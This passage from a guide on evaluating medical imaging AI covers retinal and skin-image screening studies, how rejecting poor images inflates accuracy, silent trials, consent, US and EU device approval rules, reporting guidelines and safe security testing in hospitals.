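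Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, sometimes of eyes they believed to be healthy. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure based on usable pictures would not have shown these problems. The study was designed to find such problems, not to measure how often the model was wrong, so it is strong evidence about the workflow but weak evidence about missed disease.

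*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger Thai study, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system correctly judged whether patients had sight-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines people with signs of eye disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose pictures were unusable. Only the last group reflects the problem that Beede and colleagues saw. Google Research says that the model has since provided more than a million screenings, but that total can't be used to work out how many patients left without a result.

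More recently, Duggal et al. (2025) compared three other eye-screening products in India. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80%, and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, ranged from 14% to 96%. A product with 14% specificity sends 86 of every 100 healthy people for an unnecessary examination. Two more companies could have taken part, but one declined and the other withdrew after an interim analysis showed low specificity, so the published range may make the products on the market look better than they are.

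### A test procedure for a skin-image model

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that sorts moles into "suspicious" and "harmless" from phone pictures. It recruits patients who are about to have a mole removed and consent to extra photographs. A nurse takes eight photographs of each mole before the operation. A laboratory examines every mole afterwards, so the correct answer doesn't depend on anybody's reading of a picture.

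| Photograph | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Reference, taken twice | Even white light of about 500 lux, 15 cm away, first phone |
| Dim room | About 100 lux |
| Warm lamp | 500 lux of yellower light |
| Side light | 500 lux from one side, which leaves a shadow |
| Farther away | 30 cm instead of 15 cm |
| Second phone | A different make, otherwise as the reference |
| After marking | Surgical ink around the mole, otherwise as the reference |

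The nurse puts the phone down between the two reference pictures, so that they differ as much as two ordinary attempts would. The ink picture comes last and adds almost no work, because the surgeon was going to mark the skin anyway. The other pictures should be taken in random order.

Distance matters here, as it does on the road, because an object farther from the camera takes up fewer pixels. Through a phone camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, a mole 6 mm wide is 120 pixels wide at 15 cm and 60 at 30 cm. If the app shrinks the picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 400 without cropping it first, those widths fall to 12 and 6 pixels. The tester should find out what the app does to the picture before the model receives it.

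The hospital can't vary skin tone within one patient, so it has to recruit enough people with light, medium and dark skin and report the results for each group separately. It should measure skin tone instead of inferring it from ethnicity. The patients in Young and colleagues' study were mostly older and white, and the researchers had too few other patients to check whether the results applied to darker skin. A phone's automatic exposure may also affect the groups differently, for example by brightening a close-up of dark skin until the mole loses contrast.

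The next step is the quality gate, software that rejects pictures that are too dark, blurred or badly framed. The tester sets the gate's limits beforehand and also runs the model on the rejected pictures, without using those answers for care. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the gate prevented wrong answers or only reduced the number of patients who got an answer.

The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a gate. Based on its calibration, the main classifier in Young and colleagues' study should have been right 90.7% of the time on the clinic cases, but it was right only 77.2% of the time. It was also about as confident about two skin conditions missing from its training data as it was about melanomas. A version trained to decline difficult cases was no better at choosing which to decline.

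The tester then keeps three counts for each condition and skin-tone group:

- Rejected images, along with the number of patients who still have no result after the permitted retakes.
- Changed diagnoses, meaning moles whose answer differs from the one for the first reference picture.
- Missed cancers, meaning melanomas that the model called harmless.

Comparing the two reference pictures gives the baseline rate of changed diagnoses. If the diagnosis changes for 5% of moles between those pictures and for 14% in the dim room, poor light accounts for about 9 percentage points of the 14%.

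With 200 moles, the hospital has 1,600 photographs but only 200 independent cases, or fewer if some patients have several moles. If 20 of the moles are melanomas and the model misses none, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 melanomas without a miss, as with the driving runs. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so a single hospital is unlikely to find 59 in each skin-tone group. If it doesn't, it should report that it has not established a miss rate for people with dark skin, even if few diagnoses changed between photographs of the same mole.

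### How rejecting poor images raises accuracy

A hypothetical clinic photographs 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have skin cancer. The photos include 800 clear ones and 200 poor ones. The cancer rate is the same in both groups, so 40 of the cancers are in the clear photos and 10 are in the poor ones.

On the clear pictures, the model finds 36 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flags 36 of the 760 healthy patients. On the poor ones, it finds 5 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flags 55 of the 190 healthy patients. The clinic then switches on a gate that rejects all 200 poor pictures.

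| Outcome | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 1,000 | 800 |
| Correct results | 900 (90%) | 760 (95%) |
| False alarms | 91 | 36 |
| Cancers found | 41 | 36 |
| Cancers called harmless | 9 | 4 |
| Cancers without a result | 0 | 10 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 95% without any change to the model. The model classifies fewer cancers as harmless, but also detects fewer, and a fifth of the patients get no result.

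The benefit to patients depends on what happens to the 200. If they all see a specialist who makes no mistakes, the clinic finds 46 cancers in total, five more than without the gate. If only half of those with cancer attend, it finds 41, the same as without the gate. If fewer attend, the clinic finds fewer cancers than it would without the gate, even though the reported accuracy is still 95%. In Thailand the appointment was at another clinic on another day, which is hard for patients without a car or paid leave.

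If retaking the pictures produces clear ones for 160 of the 200 patients, only 40 need the appointment. A report should therefore give accuracy for the patients who got a result, the share who got none, and the number of cancers found among everyone who came.

### Why results may not carry over to another clinic

A model's accuracy and the share of its positive results that are right depend on how common the disease is, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The best of the three products in Duggal et al.'s comparison had a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 96% and an accuracy of 88.4%, which implies that about 27% of the cases had the disease. At that prevalence, roughly 86% of the product's positive results would be right. In a clinic with 5% prevalence, its accuracy would rise to 94.6%, but only about 47% of its positive results would be right. Calling every patient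 in that clinic healthy would be 95% accurate. A buyer should ask for sensitivity and specificity and calculate the other figures from the prevalence among the clinic's own patients.

Sensitivity and specificity can change with the hospital and its equipment. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, a 2025 review, cites an analysis of published tests in which radiology models were run on data from outside the place where they were developed. Accuracy fell in 81% of the tests. In about a quarter of them, AUC fell by at least 0.10, where an AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. With phone pictures, the equipment may change without the clinic's involvement, because patients buy new phones and software updates alter how phones process images.

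Image quality also depends on who takes the photograph. MDedge reports that in eye screening at the Temple University health system, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Training is a likely reason, and a researcher quoted in the report suggested robotic cameras to reduce operator error. The patients and rooms may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a trial run by specialist photographers would have greatly underestimated the share of images rejected in primary care.

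A model that tests well can still mislead patients who retake photographs if there are no rules for handling retakes. If a model flags a particular melanoma in 80% of photographs and its errors are independent, a worried patient who takes three pictures has a 49% chance of getting at least one "harmless" answer, and may believe it. An app could instead treat the mole as suspicious if any picture is flagged, which would catch more cancers but cause more false alarms. The trial has to use the same rule as the product.

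Finally, a clinician can correct the model or be misled by it. A dermatologist who sees purple ink around a mole can discount a high score. But Young and colleagues cite evidence that wrong predictions mislead even experts, and *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (2026) notes that the way software presents its findings on chest X-rays affects doctors' accuracy and trust. In the larger Thai study, a regional retina specialist checked every image after the model had read it. A clinic that drops this check has less protection against the model's errors than the study had, even with the same model, camera and nurses.

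## Protecting patients and clinics during tests

When a team tests a car on a closed track, it protects people mainly by keeping them away from the car. A medical test often needs pictures of patients, so the team has to limit what it asks of patients and control who sees the model's output. Both are easier if the team answers as many questions as possible before any patient takes part.

### From stored images to silent mode

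The safest order is to test on stored images first, then on phantoms (objects that imitate part of the body) and healthy volunteers, and finally in silent mode.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stored images | Whether edited light, blur or a pasted pattern changes the answer on cases with a known diagnosis | What printing, the room and the camera do to the picture |
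| Phantoms | The effect of light, distance and a printed pattern, with as many repeats as the team wants | How the model handles living tissue and real disease |
| Healthy volunteers | Whether staff can take usable pictures of people who move, and how often the model raises false alarms | How often the model misses disease |
| Silent mode | How often the model errs on the clinic's own patients and equipment | Whether its errors would mislead clinicians |

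A phantom for a skin camera might be a sheet of silicone with painted moles, and one for a CT scanner might be a plastic chest with artificial tumours. The team can scan the plastic chest fifty times, which it could never do to a person because every scan adds radiation. But a model trained on images of patients may give erratic answers for silicone. The team should first check that the model can tell the painted melanomas from the painted harmless moles without any pattern in view. If it can't, a wrong answer with the pattern in view is weak evidence that the pattern would cause errors with patients.

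Testing on healthy volunteers adds hair, movement and real skin. If the model wrongly flags 10% of harmless moles, a study of 100 volunteers with one mole each will produce about ten false alarms. A dermatologist should therefore look at each flagged mole before anyone contacts the volunteer.

Other names for silent mode include "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most studies reported standard accuracy measures, but far fewer checked the model's answers against what was wrong with the patients at the site. The CANAIRI project is now developing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

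It can be difficult to establish whether a model's answer was correct. *The silent trial* tested a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images, and counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. But the decision to operate also depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement, so if a patient with an obstructed kidney refused surgery, the model's correct answer could count as an error. The skin-image test described earlier avoids this problem because a laboratory examines every mole.

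### Why a misleading pattern should not affect a diagnosis

A patient gains nothing from a diagnosis based on a picture altered to mislead the model, and could be seriously harmed if the model classifies a melanoma as benign. Consent does not justify this risk, because the team can get the same measurement without taking it. The team can run the model on the altered picture separately and compare the result with that for an ordinary picture, while the doctor uses only the ordinary picture.

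Testing whether a misled model would also mislead a doctor is harder, since doctors have to see the wrong answers. Researchers can use old cases in which the diagnosis is certain and treatment has finished, so that no patient's care depends on what the doctors decide. The doctors read the images with the model's output beside them. Because they are research participants, they need to give consent and should learn afterwards which outputs were wrong. They may take less care than they would in a clinic, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for protecting patients.

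*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) also recommends stress testing before live use. It uses "adversarial inputs" broadly, for cases such as severe metal artefacts and unusual anatomy, but testing before live use makes sense for printed patterns too.

### Ethics approval and consent

Many ethics boards are still working out how to review AI studies. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the review to how mature the project is and how much it could affect people. The University of Washington uses a similar approach for research at its medical school. Its board reviews one stage of development at a time, and studies in the first two stages must not affect anyone's care. The board also requires review of some studies that use only de-identified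 data, because AI can make it easier to identify the people in the data. A team should therefore ask its board whether a test needs review, even if the test uses only stored images.

The consent form for extra photographs should state how many pictures the staff will take, that some will include a pattern meant to mislead software, and that refusing will not affect treatment. It should also name everyone who will receive the pictures, including the app's manufacturer if the app sends them to a server.

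In its *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), the MRCT Center asks review boards to check that participants know whether researchers may keep their data for developing algorithms after they withdraw. Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, distinguishes deleting a patient's data from retraining a model already trained on it, and advises teams not to promise retraining unless it is feasible. A tester can avoid this problem by not training any model on the study's images. The manufacturer must agree to this too, or images with misleading patterns could end up in the training data for the next version of its app.

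Tests should not expose patients to extra radiation or delay their care. To test phone pictures of X-rays, a team can photograph existing X-rays on film or on a screen, as Phillips and colleagues did for CheXphoto. Tests that need repeated scans should use a phantom instead of a patient.

### Separating the test from the patient's record

A skin photograph without a name can still identify someone through a tattoo, and the phone may have stored the time and place in the file. The team should remove that information, replace the patient's name with a code, and keep the list of codes on a different system.

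Altered images should go to a research server that has no connection to the hospital's image archive. Each one needs a label, such as "Altered for research, not for diagnosis". A label inside the picture could change the model's answer, as surgical ink did in Winkler and colleagues' study, so the software can add the label in a border on every copy that people open and leave it off the copy that goes to the model.

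A test may also reveal real disease. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this problem for models that run silently, which may produce information that a doctor could have acted on. Passing on every alarm would end silent mode and worry many healthy people. A better plan is for a named clinician outside the research team to review worrying findings by a set deadline, using ordinary images, and contact the patient's doctor if the concern is justified. The team should save the model's answer before this review so that the clinician's opinion cannot influence the score.

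### When a study needs approval in the United States

The US device rules can apply to imaging software even when a study uses only data, according to the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R. A study of a device's safety or effectiveness normally comes under the rules for an investigational device exemption (IDE), which lets researchers use a device in a clinical study before it is approved for sale.

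Some diagnostic studies are exempt from most of these rules. eCFR's *§ 812.2 Applicability* lists the conditions. The device must carry the required labelling, and the testing must:

- be noninvasive;
- not require invasive sampling that presents a significant risk;
- not introduce energy into the patient by design;
- not serve as a diagnosis unless another medically established method confirms it.

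An extra X-ray would fail the condition on energy. Ordinary photographs probably meet it, though the team should mention any built-in lamp or flash in its application.

Silent mode is one way to meet the last condition, and the hospital group Mass General Brigham gives it as an example in its draft *Guidance for Deploying Medical Image-based Software*. The guidance also suggests that a study might qualify if radiologists see the output but are reminded to use their own judgement. That reminder would be poor protection in a patch test, because wrong predictions can mislead even experts. An exempt study still needs the ethics board's approval.

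If the study is not exempt, the board decides whether it poses a significant risk. A nonsignificant-risk study does not need an application to the FDA, but it still needs the board's approval, informed consent, monitoring and records. A significant-risk study needs the FDA's approval before it starts, according to UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance*. The FDA can overrule the board's decision. A study in which doctors relied on a deliberately misled model to rule out melanoma would probably count as significant risk, because a missed cancer can be fatal.

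### When a study needs approval in the European Union

EU law defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation that involves at least one person and assesses a device's safety or performance. The rules that apply depend mainly on the study's purpose and whether the device has a CE mark, which shows that it meets the legal requirements for sale. The table follows the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2023), a non-binding guide.

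| Study | Main rule |
|---|---|
| A manufacturer gathers evidence to get a CE mark for a new app | Article 62, with the full requirements for clinical investigations |
| A manufacturer follows up a CE-marked app in its intended use, with extra procedures that are invasive or burdensome | Article 74(1), with notice to the national authorities at least 30 days before the start |
| A hospital independently tests a CE-marked app | Article 82, with basic EU requirements and any national ones |

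How burdensome a procedure is depends mostly on how the patient experiences it, and the guide lists discomfort, fear and disruption to daily life as burdens. Two more photographs of an arm are unlikely to be burdensome, but repeated photographs of an intimate area might be. National law also governs the ethics review, so a study in three countries may have to follow three sets of rules.

These rules may change, so a team should check the current text before applying. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described a proposal to simplify EU device law.

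### What researchers should report

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline, covers small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. Researchers who follow it should report safety problems, errors and how people worked with the system, as well as its accuracy. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol that researchers write before a clinical trial, and CONSORT-AI covers reports of completed randomised trials.

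Under the 2020 SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI guidelines, researchers should report the model version, the skills its users need, how staff obtain the input images, what happens to poor images, and how errors are analysed. The item on poor images matters most for tests of lighting and distance, where rejecting such images can inflate the accuracy figure.

The 2020 AI checklists were written to extend SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010, but researchers should use them with the newer versions of those general guidelines. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) updates the guideline for protocols, and CONSORT 2025 updates the one for trial reports. *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* describes a new section on open science and more emphasis on harms. For now, a team can complete the relevant 2025 checklist and add the AI items from 2020.

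Few products seem to reach this stage. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, researchers could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials. None of the three AI guidelines was designed for a silent trial or a patch test, but a team running either can still use their items on versions, images and errors, and should add the matched pictures without a pattern.

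### A protocol for a skin-camera study

The hospital in the earlier example planned eight photographs of each of 200 moles before surgeons removed them. Suppose it adds two more photographs of each mole, one with a plain card beside it and one with a card of the same size showing a misleading pattern. The study might run as follows.

1. **Preparation.** The team tries the pattern on stored images and a silicone phantom. If the pattern has no more effect than the plain card, the team drops both pictures from the patient study.
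2. **Approval.** The application names the app and its version, and states that the model will not change during the study. It also states that no output will reach the patient, the surgeon or the medical record. The ethics board confirms which device rules apply.
3. **Consent.** A researcher who is not treating the patient explains the study at least a day before the operation. Patients can refuse the two card pictures and still take part in the rest.
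4. **Clinical pictures.** The clinic takes any photographs it needs for treatment with its own camera before the research phones come out.
5. **Research pictures.** A nurse takes the ten photographs, which need about five minutes at 30 seconds each. The cards are clean and disposable, and no adhesive touches the skin. The nurse stops if the patient asks or the surgeon is ready.
6. **Transfer.** On the same day, the team moves the files to the research server, removes names and locations, labels the altered images and wipes the phones.
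7. **Safety review.** Within two working days, an independent dermatologist checks the ordinary pictures for other suspicious moles nearby. The surgeon hears about any concern by telephone.
8. **Scoring.** The model runs on the research server. The laboratory examines every mole as usual, without seeing the model's answers.
9. **Deletion.** A second person rescores a sample of the pictures, and the team then deletes the altered images by the date in the consent form.

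If the app works only through the manufacturer's server, the team needs a written agreement that the manufacturer will not keep the pictures or train on them. The team should also use a test account so that the results cannot appear in a patient's file.

The consent form has to explain what happens if a patient withdraws. If they withdraw before the analysis, the team deletes their pictures and results. If they withdraw afterwards, the team deletes their pictures, but their result stays in the published totals.

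The team has to delete the images from the server, its backups and any copies that went to reviewers or the manufacturer. Someone signs a list of the deleted files' numbers, without images. The team keeps the model's answers, the photographic conditions and the laboratory diagnoses. Device law may require the team to keep some study records for years, so the application should specify which files it can delete and when. Nobody can run a newer model on the altered images after deletion, so the second scorer has to check them first.

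### Security tests inside hospitals

Testing whether someone could change a scan after the scanner has made it requires access to the hospital's computers, unlike testing a card placed beside a mole. A mistake during this kind of test could interrupt care for patients outside the study. *CT-GAN* (2019) reports a penetration test at a hospital. Such a test needs the hospital's permission before it begins.

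The permission should be in writing and come from people with authority over both the network and the clinical department. It should name the machines, the methods, the dates, the systems testers must leave alone and the people who can stop the test. If another company owns or maintains the hospital's scanner, that company may also have to agree.

The safest target is a spare or retired machine, disconnected from the hospital network and loaded with phantom images. If the test must use a working scanner, the hospital should choose hours with no booked patients and keep another scanner ready for emergencies. Clinical engineers, who maintain the hospital's medical equipment, should be present because they can recognise a fault and restore the settings. They should scan a phantom before and after the test and compare the two scans before the next patient arrives.

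The testers report any weakness to the hospital and the manufacturer, and to the regulator if it could harm patients. The regulator is the FDA in the United States and the national authority for medical devices in the EU. The EU also has cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, MDCG 2019-16, which CCMO, the Dutch authority for medical research, lists in its *European guidance documents*. If the testers find signs that someone has already altered a patient's scan, they should stop at once and tell the clinical department so that a doctor can check the diagnosis.
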